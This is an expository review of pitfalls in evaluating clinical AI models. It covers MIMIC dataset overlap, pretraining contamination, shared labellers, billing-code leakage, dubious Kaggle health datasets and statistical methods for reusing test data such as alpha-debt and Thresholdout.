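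In *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*, Yu, Collaco and colleagues (2026) trained mortality models on about 5,000 patients from each MIMIC dataset and tested each model on the other dataset. AUROC averaged 0.846 in these tests, slightly above the 0.836 in internal tests. They acknowledge in their protocol that both datasets come from one hospital but don't mention the admissions that appear in both.

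Shared patients probably explain little of that result. The MIMIC-IV sample was about 7% of the dataset's 65,366 intensive-care patients. If it was drawn at random, it would include only about 7% of the MIMIC-III sample, even if every MIMIC-III patient were also in MIMIC-IV. The models also had only 36 inputs, which limits their ability to memorise individual patients.

The shared hospital may matter more. The same team tested how well models transfer between MIMIC-IV and eICU, and the table averages the results for three types of model.

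| Mortality, AUROC | Model trained on the other dataset | Model trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on eICU patients | 0.798 | 0.816 |
| Tested on MIMIC-IV patients | 0.834 | 0.856 |

Moving a model between hospitals lowered performance by about 0.02 in each direction, while moving it between the two MIMIC datasets did not lower it at all. Chance may account for part of such a small difference, but it is also what one would expect if patients, staff and record-keeping at one hospital stay fairly similar over time. The MIMIC-III test would not count as external under the definition that Rockenschaub and colleagues used.

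### One hospital under several names

MIMIC-CXR and MIMIC-IV also have a documented overlap. They use the same patient numbers and date shifts, so researchers can link an X-ray to the hospital stay it came from. This is useful for models that combine images with blood tests, but both datasets come from the same hospital, so using them together cannot show how much performance varies between hospitals. A study that lists MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV, MIMIC-CXR and eICU as four sources has data from one Boston hospital and one pool of other hospitals.

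Linked datasets also need a single split by patient. If a team splits MIMIC-IV and MIMIC-CXR separately, a patient's blood tests may land in the training set and the same patient's X-rays in the test set. Preventing this is much easier than with MIMIC-III, because MIMIC-IV and MIMIC-CXR use the same patient numbers. The linked patients are also not a random sample of MIMIC-IV, because MIMIC-CXR includes only patients who had an X-ray in the emergency department.

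### What pretrained networks have already seen

X-ray studies increasingly start from a foundation model, a network that another group has trained on a large collection of images. Researchers use it to turn each X-ray into a list of numbers, then train a small classifier on those numbers. They may keep the external dataset out of the classifier's training data without noticing that the foundation model was trained on it.

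*Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 public models and checked their model cards, in which developers describe how they built the models. Three of the cards name at least one of the standard X-ray datasets.

| Model | Learned from | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
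| TorchXRayVision (2020) | Images with disease labels | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| RAD-DINO (2024) | Images alone | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| MedGemma (2026) | Images with text | Named | Not named | Not named | Not named |

None of the four datasets is clearly new to the first two models. Three may be new to MedGemma, if its model card is complete. No model card lists VinDr-CXR, the Vietnamese collection. The team treated two other datasets, ReXGradient-160K (from 79 American sites) and TAIX-Ray (from a hospital in Aachen, Germany), as unseen by all 18 models. Only TAIX-Ray was released after all 18, so only its release date supports that assumption.

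It also matters whether a network was trained on the diagnoses as well as the images. RAD-DINO was trained on Stanford X-rays without their diagnoses, whereas TorchXRayVision was trained with them. Testing TorchXRayVision on the same images could therefore partly measure memorization of those diagnoses.

*TorchXRayVision* (2021) presents a software library of the same name, partly as a way to test models on several external datasets. The library also includes ready-made classifiers, and those with "all" in their names were trained on as many datasets as were available at the time. Anyone testing one of these on PadChest should first check whether PadChest was in its training data. The library also has classifiers trained on a single dataset, which make an external test much easier to arrange.

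The training data of newer models can be harder to trace. *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography* (2025) lists 15 datasets in its acknowledgement, including all four standard ones and VinDr-CXR, but does not separate training data from test data there.

The same problem can affect an internal test. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) uses MedGemma among other models and divides MIMIC-CXR into 60% training, 30% test and 10% validation data. MedGemma had already been trained on MIMIC-CXR, so its earlier training data may include some of the images in the new test set.

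### Evidence of memorisation

A model may train on an image without remembering it or scoring higher as a result. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, tested for such effects in models that answer questions about medical images. To their knowledge, this was the first controlled audit of its kind.

One of their tests used the order of the questions. A model trained on a published file may assign the questions a higher probability in their published order than in a shuffled one, so the team compared the published order with 10,000 random shuffles. On a public copy of the OmniMedVQA benchmark, all five medical and general models they tested assigned a higher probability to the published order. BLIP-2, an older model with no known medical training, did not. This is good evidence that the five had trained on the file, but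 it doesn't measure how much their answers improved as a result.

In another test, researchers searched 1.85 million figures from medical papers for benchmark images. One image-matching network found an extremely close match for 19.8% of the images in the SLAKE benchmark, and a stricter network found one for 4.2%. The researchers then inspected all 20 images flagged by either network. In 19 cases the match showed the same view of a different patient, and one case was ambiguous. Chest X-rays look so alike that a near match is weak evidence of a copy. Models were also not consistently more confident of the correct answers for the flagged images.

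Two further tests gave false alarms of widespread leakage. They flagged questions that a model answered suspiciously well compared with other models. When the team added BLIP-2, it showed the same pattern.

The audit did not test MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert or PadChest, so we cannot tell from these results how much a model gains from having seen the standard X-ray datasets. For clinical text, the closest earlier work that Xu and colleagues knew of was a 2021 study by Lehman and colleagues, which concerned privacy rather than inflated scores. It examined whether a language model trained on clinical notes would reveal sensitive information about patients.

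*CheXGenBench* (2025) argues that general image generators probably weren't trained on MIMIC-CXR, because PhysioNet requires credentials to access it and because these models handle medical images poorly without extra training. Both points are reasonable, but they are indirect evidence. A model can perform poorly on images it was trained on, especially if they were a tiny share of its training data. The credential requirement also doesn't apply to ChestX-ray14, which anyone can download.

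An experiment by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues offers some indirect reassurance. They trained pairs of networks on MIMIC-CXR without labels, then compared which X-rays each network placed closest to a given image. Two networks trained on entirely different patients with the same random seed shared 78% of an image's nearest neighbours, compared with 59% for two trained on the same patients with different seeds. The choice of patients had less effect than the random seed. But all the patients came from Boston. The team also compared the networks on images that neither had seen, so the experiment could not detect memorised images.

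Researchers can avoid most of the uncertainty by starting from a network that has not trained on X-rays. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues, 2026) compared such networks across seven X-ray datasets. The best starting point for adult patients was DINOv3, a general image model, with images of 512 × 512 pixels. The comparison did not include models pretrained on X-rays, so it does not show how much accuracy, if any, researchers lose by avoiding them.

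### When two datasets share a labeller

The CheXpert labeller also labelled MIMIC-CXR, so a model can learn one of the labeller's mistakes from one dataset and be scored as correct for repeating it on the other.

This requires a mistake that the model can predict from the image. Suppose patients who have just been treated for a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) still have a chest tube, and the software misreads the phrase their reports use for "no longer collapsed" as a pneumothorax. Among 1,000 test X-rays, 50 show a real pneumothorax and another 50 show only the tube. The software labels all 100 as positive. One model has learned to flag both tubes and pneumothoraces, while a better one flags only pneumothoraces.

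| | Flags tubes too | Flags only collapsed lungs |
|---|---|---|
| Precision against software labels | 100% | 100% |
| Recall against software labels | 100% | 50% |
| Precision against radiologists' labels | 50% | 100% |
| Recall against radiologists' labels | 100% | 100% |

The worse model scores higher against the software labels, and it would do so both in Boston and at Stanford. An external test with the same labeller would therefore seem to confirm the wrong choice of model. Random labelling mistakes, by contrast, usually lower the score in both places, because a model cannot predict them from the image.

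Choices made after labelling can have the same effect. If a team counts uncertain findings as negative in both datasets, a model can miss faint signs of pneumonia without lowering its score on either test.

It is unclear how much a shared labeller raises scores. In Pooch and colleagues' experiment, the MIMIC-CXR model did better on CheXpert than the ChestX-ray14 model. The shared labeller may have helped, but MIMIC-CXR also supplied more training images, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The eight leaderboard models in *CheXternal* performed about as well as radiologists on NIH images labelled by other radiologists, so they had probably not learned many of the labelling software's mistakes. But the CheXpert leaderboard also used radiologists' labels, which would have favoured models that had not learned those mistakes.

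### The lineage of one external test

These links can combine in a single study. A typical example, similar to the cross-hospital tests in the comparison of 18 public models, has three stages:

1. RAD-DINO's developers trained it on images from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest.
2. A research team uses RAD-DINO to convert MIMIC-CXR images into numbers, then trains a classifier on them to detect fluid around the lung. The labels come from the CheXpert labeller.
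3. The team tests the classifier on CheXpert images with labels from the same software, and reports an external test.

The table marks what this test shares with the earlier stages, and what would change with a different external dataset.

| Shared with the earlier stages | CheXpert | PadChest | VinDr-CXR | TAIX-Ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital that supplied the classifier's training data | No | No | No | No |
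| Dataset used to train RAD-DINO | **Yes** | **Yes** | Not named | No |
| Labelling software | **Yes** | No | No | No |
| Country of the classifier's training data | **Yes** | No | No | No |

Researchers normally check the first row, and by that criterion all four tests are external. The CheXpert test still has three other links. Even if RAD-DINO's training data did not include the test images, it included others taken at Stanford, so the model was already trained on images from the hospital's scanners and image processing.

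Replacing RAD-DINO with DINOv3 would remove the link through X-ray pretraining but leave the shared labeller, and switching to PadChest would do the reverse. TAIX-Ray has none of the four links, but it consists of bedside X-rays from one German hospital, often of patients too ill to stand. If the score fell on TAIX-Ray, the team would still have to work out whether the earlier tests had been too easy or the new patients were harder to diagnose.

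## How one dataset's flaws reach many studies

When many teams use the same dataset, a mistake that its records make easy to commit can appear in dozens of papers. Some of these mistakes can go undetected even in an external test that shares no patients, labels or pretraining with the development data. One common mistake of this kind in MIMIC research is using billing codes to predict what will happen during a hospital stay.

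### Billing codes that contain the outcome

Hospital staff finalise these codes only after discharge. Using them to predict death during the same stay is therefore a form of data leakage, because the model relies on information that no doctor would have in time.

Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, describe a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain, is diagnosed with appendicitis, goes into septic shock, and several days later has a cardiac arrest and dies. On the first day, the record could contain only a code for abdominal pain. The final list of codes also includes appendicitis, septic shock and cardiac arrest. A model trained on final lists can easily "predict" this death, but on the day of admission it would have had almost no information to use.

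To test how well codes alone could predict death, the team built three kinds of model without vital signs, laboratory results or medications. They used 422,534 MIMIC-IV admissions of 180,640 patients, and about 2% of the admissions ended in death. No patient appeared in both the training and test sets. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976, and the other two models reached 0.973 and 0.971. All three scored higher than published models that also used much of the rest of the record.

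The most influential codes help explain the high scores. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by 220, which would raise a 1% risk to about 69%. Brain death multiplied the odds by 113, and a palliative care encounter by 98. In a second model, the two most important codes were palliative care and a do-not-resuscitate order, which often record how doctors responded to a patient who was already dying. A third model relied partly on a code for a minor eye injury. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that staff may record such minor problems when a patient is otherwise stable.

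Some codes do not leak anything, because doctors usually know about conditions like diabetes or a broken leg soon after a patient arrives. The team did not compare the final codes with those available at admission, so the experiment does not show how much of the 0.976 comes from leakage.

The team also reviewed 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV, choosing those with the most citations per year. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome within the same stay, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used diagnosis codes as inputs. The sample favours influential papers, whose methods other teams are more likely to copy. The 40.2% covers any use of the codes, including by papers that may have gained very little from them. Even so, the documentation of both datasets states that the codes are assigned after discharge, and many researchers either missed or ignored this.

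Testing the model at a second hospital would probably not reveal the problem. If that hospital also finalises its codes after discharge, a code for cardiac arrest will be just as informative there, and AUROC will stay high. The model would fail only when someone used it on the ward, at either hospital, because the code would not exist yet.

One remedy is to use only codes from earlier admissions. But the counts in this study imply that about 43% of admissions were the patient's first in the dataset and would have no earlier codes. Even old codes can change during disputes with insurers. Flags that mark a condition as "present on admission" do not solve the problem, because coders add them after assigning the codes. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time at which each item entered the record, but MIMIC does not provide this for diagnoses.

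### What copies leave out

Datasets can also acquire flaws after their release. Kaggle, the contest website, and Hugging Face both let users upload datasets. Someone who wants convenient training data may keep only the images and disease labels, then upload this reduced version for others. Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2024) studied what happens to medical images on these sites in *Copycats*.

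Their main example is the ISIC archive of skin images, from a series of contests on detecting melanoma. In May 2024 they found 27 related datasets on Hugging Face and 640 on Kaggle. The original contest datasets take up 38 GB and the Kaggle versions 2.35 TB, about 62 times as much. Some versions add useful annotations or crop the images. Several of the popular ones, with around 13,000 downloads, are missing either the original source or the licence.

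The team also searched Kaggle for copies of other medical datasets in October 2024. The table converts their percentages back into counts.

| Original dataset | Copies on Kaggle | Size of original | Total size of copies | Copies with a licence | Copies with any description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 47 | 440 GB | 342 GB | 9 | 5 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 47 | 42 GB | 655 GB | 28 | 46 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 13 | 554 GB | 62 GB | 6 | 3 |
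| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 141 | 3 GB | 468 GB | 60 | 38 |

These counts are approximate because the team kept some entries it could not identify and a few trained models that users had uploaded as datasets. The CheXpert copies take up less space than the original partly because people usually share an 11 GB version with smaller images.

MIMIC-CXR should have no public copies, since its users promise not to share access. The copies that state a licence list four different ones between them, although the original has only one. On Hugging Face, the team found a version of MIMIC-CXR with no documentation. Anyone who downloads such a copy may never see the access rules or the explanation of how the labels were made.

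Losing patient ID numbers affects test scores more directly, because users cannot split the data by patient without them. Suppose a random split puts 80% of the images in the training set and the rest in the test set. For a test image from a patient with four images, the chance that at least one of the other three is in the training set is 1 − 0.2³, or about 99%.

Merging datasets can create problems. If a user unknowingly combines two copies of the same collection and randomly assigns 80% of the images to the training set, each test image has an 80% chance of having an exact duplicate there. One Kaggle entry combines three datasets, one each for Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease and "normal". A model could separate these groups by differences between scanners without learning anything about either disease.

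Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found that even among the ten original medical datasets they examined, only six clearly identified which images belonged to which patient. They did not count how many copies had lost this information, because checking often meant downloading the whole dataset, and they did not train models on the copies. How missing patient information inflates scores is well understood, but they did not estimate how many published scores it has inflated, or by how much.

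Kaggle's "usability" score is little help in judging a dataset's quality. It is based on features such as a description, a licence and a cover image. The team found datasets with a perfect score whose stated source was as vague as "uses internet sources". A dataset can also score highly when its uploader states that it will never be updated. A dataset titled "ACDC lung" contained images of hearts, apparently because two unrelated collections share the abbreviation ACDC.

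### Health datasets of unclear origin

A careful user with a copy of CheXpert can at least find the original. That is impossible for two popular Kaggle datasets, one for predicting stroke and the other for predicting diabetes, according to a news release of 10 July 2026 from the Queensland University of Technology in Australia (QUT, 2026). In the underlying paper, *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) found 125 peer-reviewed studies that had built prediction models from these datasets.

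The team checked both datasets against nine items on data origin from TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist for clinical prediction models, and neither met any of them. Outsiders could not tell when, where, why or how the data had been collected, or whether the patients existed.

*В популярных медицинских наборах данных нашли признаки ненадёжности* (Хусаинов, 2026), a Russian medical news site's report on the paper, describes oddities in the data. The stroke dataset has 5,110 records. No patient is older than 82, and the distribution of blood sugar changes abruptly after a certain group of patient numbers. Only 0.3% of values are missing, almost all of them for body mass index. The diabetes dataset has exactly 100,000 records, of which 6,939 are exact duplicates. Nearly 30,000 people have a body mass index between 27 and 28.

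None of this proves that someone invented the patients, and Gibson and colleagues do not claim that it does. With only nine variables, some real people could have identical records, and the cluster of body mass indexes might come from filling in missing values with an average. Gibson and colleagues argue that the data should not inform research or patient care because nobody can check whether the data are real.

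MIMIC is very different in this respect.

| | MIMIC-IV | Kaggle stroke data | Kaggle diabetes data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | Withheld by the uploader | Unnamed healthcare providers |
| Period | 2008–2022 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Diagnoses | Trained staff coded them from signed notes | Type of stroke not stated | Type 1 and type 2 not separated |

MIMIC's documentation has gaps too. Barlas (2025), in *A Critical Look at a Critical Care Dataset*, argues that it should explain more fully whom and what the data represent. Some pages are also inconsistent; for example, the official guide describes the clinical notes as not publicly available, although PhysioNet hosts them as a separate dataset. But these gaps are in the description of a real hospital's records, and researchers can ask the people who prepared them. The billing-code problem arose because researchers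 misused documented data, whereas the Kaggle datasets have no good documentation.

### How doubtful data gain credibility

According to Хусаинов, the uploader of the stroke data had warned that they were for education, not research. Researchers used them anyway, and some gave their own accounts of where the data came from. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026) reports that two papers attributed the stroke data to clinics in Bangladesh, while others credited clinical volunteers or records from the consulting firm McKinsey.

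When Gibson and the statistician Adrian Barnett questioned one of the stroke papers, its corresponding author defended the paper by listing 25 other articles that had used the same data. The list showed only that the dataset was popular, because the 25 teams had not independently confirmed where the patients came from.

Reviews can make the source even harder to see. Gibson and colleagues found that 86 review articles cited the models. A reader may see a table of high scores without learning that they all come from one doubtful file. Ten of the articles included in the systematic review *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction* used Kaggle data, and three used electronic health records. The ten may not all have used the same dataset, but if they did, it would be a mistake to count them as ten separate pieces of evidence.

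Re-uploads can also hide where data came from. *Clinical Stroke Risk Prediction Dataset* (2026), which appeared on another data-sharing site in January, has its own DOI, a permanent identifier used in citations. Its description closely matches that of *Stroke prediction dataset*, a copy that lists Kaggle as its source, and both misspell "relevant" as "relavant". The two probably contain the same data, but only comparing the files could confirm it. In April, *A Multi-Source Integrated Clinical Dataset for Stroke Risk Prediction* (Elzeki, 2026) combined three Kaggle datasets, including one on stroke, into 143,960 "patient records". Both the January and April titles include the word "clinical", so a later user might reasonably think the data came from a clinic.

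Gibson and colleagues found evidence that three of the models were in clinical use, and a medical device patent cited one. According to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* (2026), developers had built another 11 into computer or phone tools, and two stroke calculators were still online in July. About 67% of the stroke papers and 80% of the diabetes papers made practical recommendations. The evidence does not show that any patient was harmed, but a calculator built on invented patient data could falsely reassure someone who uses it.

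Kaggle hosts other doubtful datasets. Retraction Watch describes a collection of supposed stroke patients' faces that includes Sylvester Stallone, George Clooney, and people with Bell's palsy, a different cause of facial drooping. A paper in *Scientific Reports* used it to train a stroke detector.

Flaws also spread through datasets of real patients. IEEE Spectrum reports that 16 of 62 studies on detecting Covid-19 in lung images used children as the healthy group and adults as the sick group, without saying so. Their models could succeed by recognising age. In kidney disease, a shared dataset seems to have limited what researchers studied. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of 169 studies, found that 60 used the same 400 cases or a direct copy of them. All 60 detected existing disease rather than predicting who would develop it later.

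### Correcting shared data

Sharing also makes these problems easier to find. Gibson and colleagues could download the stroke and diabetes files and look for repeated records without asking a hospital for permission, and their findings applied to 125 studies at once. If those studies had each used private data, each could have needed its own audit. Ramadan and colleagues could also test the billing codes on the data other teams had used. They suspect that leakage is at least as common in studies of private records, but acknowledge that they have no evidence for this. The radiologists' audit of CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR labels was also possible because the data were shared.

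The team released the Kaggle findings as a preprint in February 2026, and by July journals had retracted seven articles in response. *Scientific Reports* published four of the retraction notices, for papers by El-Geneedy, Moustafa and colleagues; Hassan, Ahmad and colleagues; Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi; and Karpagam, Sarumathi and colleagues. In each case, the editors said they had lost confidence in the results because the origin of the data could not be confirmed. Of the 19 authors, two agreed with the retraction, 11 disagreed and six did not reply.

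Seven is a small share of 125, although publishers were investigating others. The team also asked for the two datasets to be removed. Kaggle told Retraction Watch that the datasets did not violate its terms, and that such datasets were meant for benchmarking and development, not as primary evidence for medical research. Using them for benchmarking and development is reasonable if authors are open about it. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* states that its 1,000 records may not come from real patients, and uses them only to compare methods.

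A dataset's faults are harder to fix than to find. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found no formal system for updating medical image datasets. The website for LIDC-IDRI, a collection of lung scans, announces errors and new labels in red text. Someone who has already downloaded the files may never see these notices, and someone using a Kaggle copy may not know the website exists. If the NIH corrected the ChestX-ray14 labels, the 47 copies on Kaggle would not change unless each uploader replaced the files.

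Corrected versions exist, but not all studies use them. Some studies use the CareVue subset of MIMIC-III, which leaves out patients shared with MIMIC-IV, but others still use the full dataset. Radiologists have also relabelled small sets of X-rays, such as the 420 NIH images in *CheXternal*. Testing on these sets is more reliable, but the much larger training data still contains the errors. It is unclear how many later studies use radiologists' labels instead of the original ones.

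A team that switches to corrected labels has to rerun earlier models before comparing them with its own, so the first teams to adopt a correction do most of this work.

A new release would not fix the billing-code problem, because the codes accurately record what the hospital billed for. The MIMIC team could remove them, but researchers also use them for legitimate purposes, such as identifying which patients had a disease or predicting a later admission.

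## Statistical procedures for reusing test data

Even a dataset without errors will produce false findings if enough teams test hypotheses on it. Suppose 20 teams each use MIMIC to test whether a different blood marker is linked to death, and none of the markers is. At the usual 5% significance level, each team has a 5% chance of a false positive, a link that appears only by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one team finds such a link is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. With 100 teams, it is over 99%.

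Statisticians have developed procedures that let researchers reuse the same data while keeping the risk of error at a known level. Some require stronger evidence from each new test, while others limit how much a researcher can learn from the test set.

### Dataset decay

A researcher who tests 20 markers in one paper normally corrects for multiple testing. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so each marker needs a p-value below 0.0025. When 20 researchers each test one marker on the same dataset, they usually make no correction. Thompson, Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets*, argue that treating the two cases differently makes no sense, because they differ only in who runs the tests and when. If either mattered, a researcher could avoid the correction by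 waiting between tests or giving some of them to colleagues.

Deciding which tests to correct together is harder. Thompson and colleagues suggest that tests by different teams need a joint correction if a single team would have corrected for them in one paper. By that rule, a study of lactate and death might not need a joint correction with a study of ventilator settings and kidney damage. But death is such a common outcome in MIMIC research that many studies probably would need to be corrected together.

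The team tested this on real data from the Human Connectome Project, a shared collection of brain scans. They checked whether the thickness of 68 brain regions was related to each of 182 measures of behaviour, which took 12,376 tests. Correcting for all the tests at once left two significant results. The team then treated each behaviour as a separate study that corrected only for its own 68 tests. With the Bonferroni correction, 29 of these 182 hypothetical studies had at least one significant result.

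Thompson and colleagues think most of the increase consists of false positives, but some of it may be real. If no brain region were related to any behaviour, a 5% error rate in each of 182 papers would produce an average of about nine papers with a false positive, not 29. Many of the behavioural measures probably overlap, so false positives could cluster and exceed nine by chance. The strict correction may also have missed some true relationships.

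### α-spending, α-investing and α-debt

Thompson and colleagues compared three rules for setting the significance level (α) when researchers run tests one after another without knowing how many will follow.

Under α-spending, all users of the dataset share a total significance level of 0.05. If each test uses half of what is left, the first gets 0.025, the second 0.0125 and the tenth about 0.00005. The levels never add up to more than 0.05, so the chance of even one false positive across all the tests is at most 0.05.

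α-investing also starts with 0.05 and stakes half of the balance on each test, but a significant result adds 0.05 to the balance. A test at level α that finds nothing costs α/(1 − α). If the first test, at 0.025, finds nothing, the balance falls to 0.0244 and the second test gets 0.0122. If the second test is significant, the balance rises to 0.0744 and the third test gets 0.0372. This rule limits the expected share of false results among the significant ones.

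α-debt, which Thompson and colleagues devised, divides 0.05 by the number of tests so far, including the current one. The first test gets 0.05, the second 0.025 and the twentieth 0.0025. Earlier results stand even though their thresholds now look too generous, so the overall risk keeps growing, but slowly. After 20 independent tests with no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is about 17%.

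The table compares the rules. The brain-scan rows give the average number of significant results, first when the studies are in random order and then when the two studies that passed the strictest correction are likely to come early.

| | No correction between studies | α-spending | α-investing | α-debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false positive in 20 tests | 64% | Under 5% | Under 5% | 17% |
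| Brain scans, random order | 44 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Brain scans, likely findings early | 44 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| What a new user must know | Nothing | Every threshold used so far | Every result so far, in order | Number of tests so far |

When the studies were in random order, α-spending and α-investing usually missed both results that survived the strictest correction, because earlier studies had already used most of the allowance for false positives.

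### Effects on sharing and access

α-spending penalises the team that collected the data. If it plans to share, its own first test has to reach 0.025 instead of 0.05, which is a reason to keep the data private. Under both α-spending and α-investing, every careless test also leaves less for everyone else, so the owner has a reason to restrict access. Thompson and colleagues count α-investing as harmless to the first team, although with their settings that team also starts at 0.025.

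α-investing has a further problem with unpublished results. Researchers publish significant findings more often than null ones, so a record based on papers would include most of the gains and few of the losses. The balance would grow and the thresholds would become too lenient.

α-debt costs the first team nothing and requires only a count of earlier tests. Even an underestimate of that count is better than no correction. In exchange, users have to accept a rising error rate. Thompson and colleagues conclude that no rule can protect the incentive to share, open access and a stable error rate all at once.

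In the letter published with *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets*, the reviewers objected that all three rules penalize later researchers. A good idea that arises ten years after a dataset's release may face a stricter threshold than a worse idea that came first. They also doubted that data "decay", because earlier tests by other people do not weaken the case for a precise hypothesis that theory and other datasets already support.

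Under α-debt, the required number of patients grows much more slowly than the significance threshold tightens. The thousandth test has a threshold of 0.00005, a thousand times stricter than the first, but needs only about three times as many patients for the same 80% chance of detecting a real effect. MIMIC-IV often has enough patients for a common condition, though not for a rare one.

### How Thresholdout works

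These rules suit studies that test whether an effect exists. A team developing a model instead wants to score it, usually many times. The safest option is a new test set for every version, but that takes a lot of data. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives a formula by which measuring the accuracy of 100 successive models to within 0.1, with 95% confidence for all of them together, takes about 415 new cases per model, or 41,000 in total.

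Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed an alternative called Thresholdout. The developer can use the training set freely but never sees the test set. Software that holds both sets answers each request as follows:

1. It computes the model's average score on the training set and on the test set.
2. It checks whether the two averages differ by more than a threshold, such as 0.04, after adding random noise to the threshold.
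3. If they do not, it returns the training score.
4. If they do, it returns the test score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. Once the budget runs out, it stops answering.

For example, if a model is right for 86% of training cases and 84% of test cases, the procedure would normally return 86%. The developer learns only that the test score is close to the training score. A model that scores 93% on the training data and 85% on the test data has overfitted, so the procedure might return 85.6%, and a budget of 20 would fall to 19.

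The noise makes the procedure differentially private, so changing any one patient's record would barely change the probability of any answer. A developer therefore learns little about individual test cases. This protection weakens only gradually as the developer asks more questions, even if each question depends on the previous answer. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) notes that developers can use the method without understanding differential privacy.

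Thresholdout would largely block the attack described earlier, in which a team submits sets of random answers for 500 patients and reverses the sets that score below 50%. Random answers are right about half the time on the training set too. With a large training set and a threshold of 0.04, Thresholdout would return the training score for about 93 of 100 random sets, so the team would not know which ones to reverse.

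### The experiment with random labels

Dwork and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 test cases and 10,000 variables. They assigned the labels at random, so no model could have a true accuracy above 50%.

Their simulated analyst kept variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both the training and test sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a simple vote. The vote was right for over 63% of the test cases because the analyst had used the same cases to choose the variables. When the analyst could access the test set only through Thresholdout, this overfitting disappeared and the reported accuracy stayed within about 0.04 of the true accuracy.

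A method that hid everything would also prevent false discoveries, so the team ran a second experiment in which 20 of the variables were weakly related to the label. The analyst still found a good model using Thresholdout.

### What the protection costs

With a threshold of 0.04, Thresholdout hides differences smaller than 0.04. If two models' test scores differ by 0.01, the median lead in the classification papers that Christodoulou and colleagues analysed, it may return only the training score for each. Thresholdout can help a developer detect overfitting, but it is a poor way to choose between models with such similar scores.

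Large neural networks create another difficulty because they can score almost perfectly on their training images, so nearly every request would exceed the threshold and use up some of the budget. Dwork and colleagues note that the comparison score need not come from the training set. A developer could use a separate validation set instead, though this would require more data.

The formal guarantee also requires far more data than most clinical test sets contain. With the theorem's constants, a budget of ten and 100 models, it would take about 14 million test cases to guarantee every answer to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Using a new test set for each model would require less than 1/300 as many cases in total. The guarantee saves data only when the number of models is enormous. For a million models, it would require about 28 million cases, compared with almost 900 million for new test sets.

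Dwork and colleagues did not intend these constants for direct use, and their experiment used looser settings that the proof does not cover. For a test set of a few hundred or a few thousand patients, the support for Thresholdout therefore comes from experiments.

In theory, noise can still help a lot. Mania and colleagues note that noise-based methods allow quadratically more tests in the worst case. Ignoring constants, if 100 adaptive tests would exhaust an ordinary test set, adding noise could allow around 10,000. Developers with large test sets may not need this protection, because adaptive overfitting on large benchmarks has mostly been small. *OpenML*, a review of a platform for sharing machine-learning data, reports no known documented case of it.

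### Thresholdout for AUROC

The original method works for scores that are averages over cases, such as accuracy. AUROC compares pairs of cases, so it needs a different version. *Test Data Reuse for the Evaluation of Continuously Evolving Classification Algorithms* (Gossmann, Pezeshk and colleagues, 2021) presents a version for AUROC developed at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software.

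FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises an experiment in which researchers changed and retrained five kinds of model over several rounds, testing them on the same fairly small test set each time. With ordinary reuse, the measured AUROC rose well above the models' true performance. Thresholdout reduced this bias but made each estimate less certain.

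Noise is especially harmful to AUROC when positive cases are rare, because it has to be large enough to hide the influence of any one patient. The filtered PadChest test described earlier has about 2,000 images and five cases of pneumothorax. One image can change accuracy by at most 0.0005, but moving a single positive case from the top of the ranking to the bottom changes AUROC by 0.2. Noise large enough to hide that change would make the AUROC useless.

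The MIMIC-CXR test has 187 positive cases, so one case can change AUROC by only about 0.005, and the noise can be much smaller. But noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 would still widen the 95% interval from about ±0.03 to ±0.05. A hospital might reasonably prefer a score that is 0.01 too high on average to one that is unbiased but less precise.

### Testing a series of model updates

A company that sells a model may want to update it several times a year, and needs to know whether each update is good enough to release. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method for checking this. The team, which came from the University of California, San Francisco, and the FDA and included Gossmann, aimed to make the method work with smaller test sets than noise-based methods require.

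The developer receives only a yes or no for each update, which sharply limits what the developer can learn. In the earlier example with 500 test cases, there are 501<sup>99</sup> possible sequences of 99 exact scores, but only 2<sup>99</sup> possible sequences of 99 yes-or-no answers.

The possible histories form a tree. The developer's second update may depend on whether the first was approved, so there are two possible second updates, then four possible third ones. Three rounds give seven possible updates and 15 rounds give 32,767, although the developer follows only one path and proposes 15. For each possible update, the method tests the hypothesis that it is unacceptable, for example because it is no better than the original model. Rejecting that hypothesis means approving the update.

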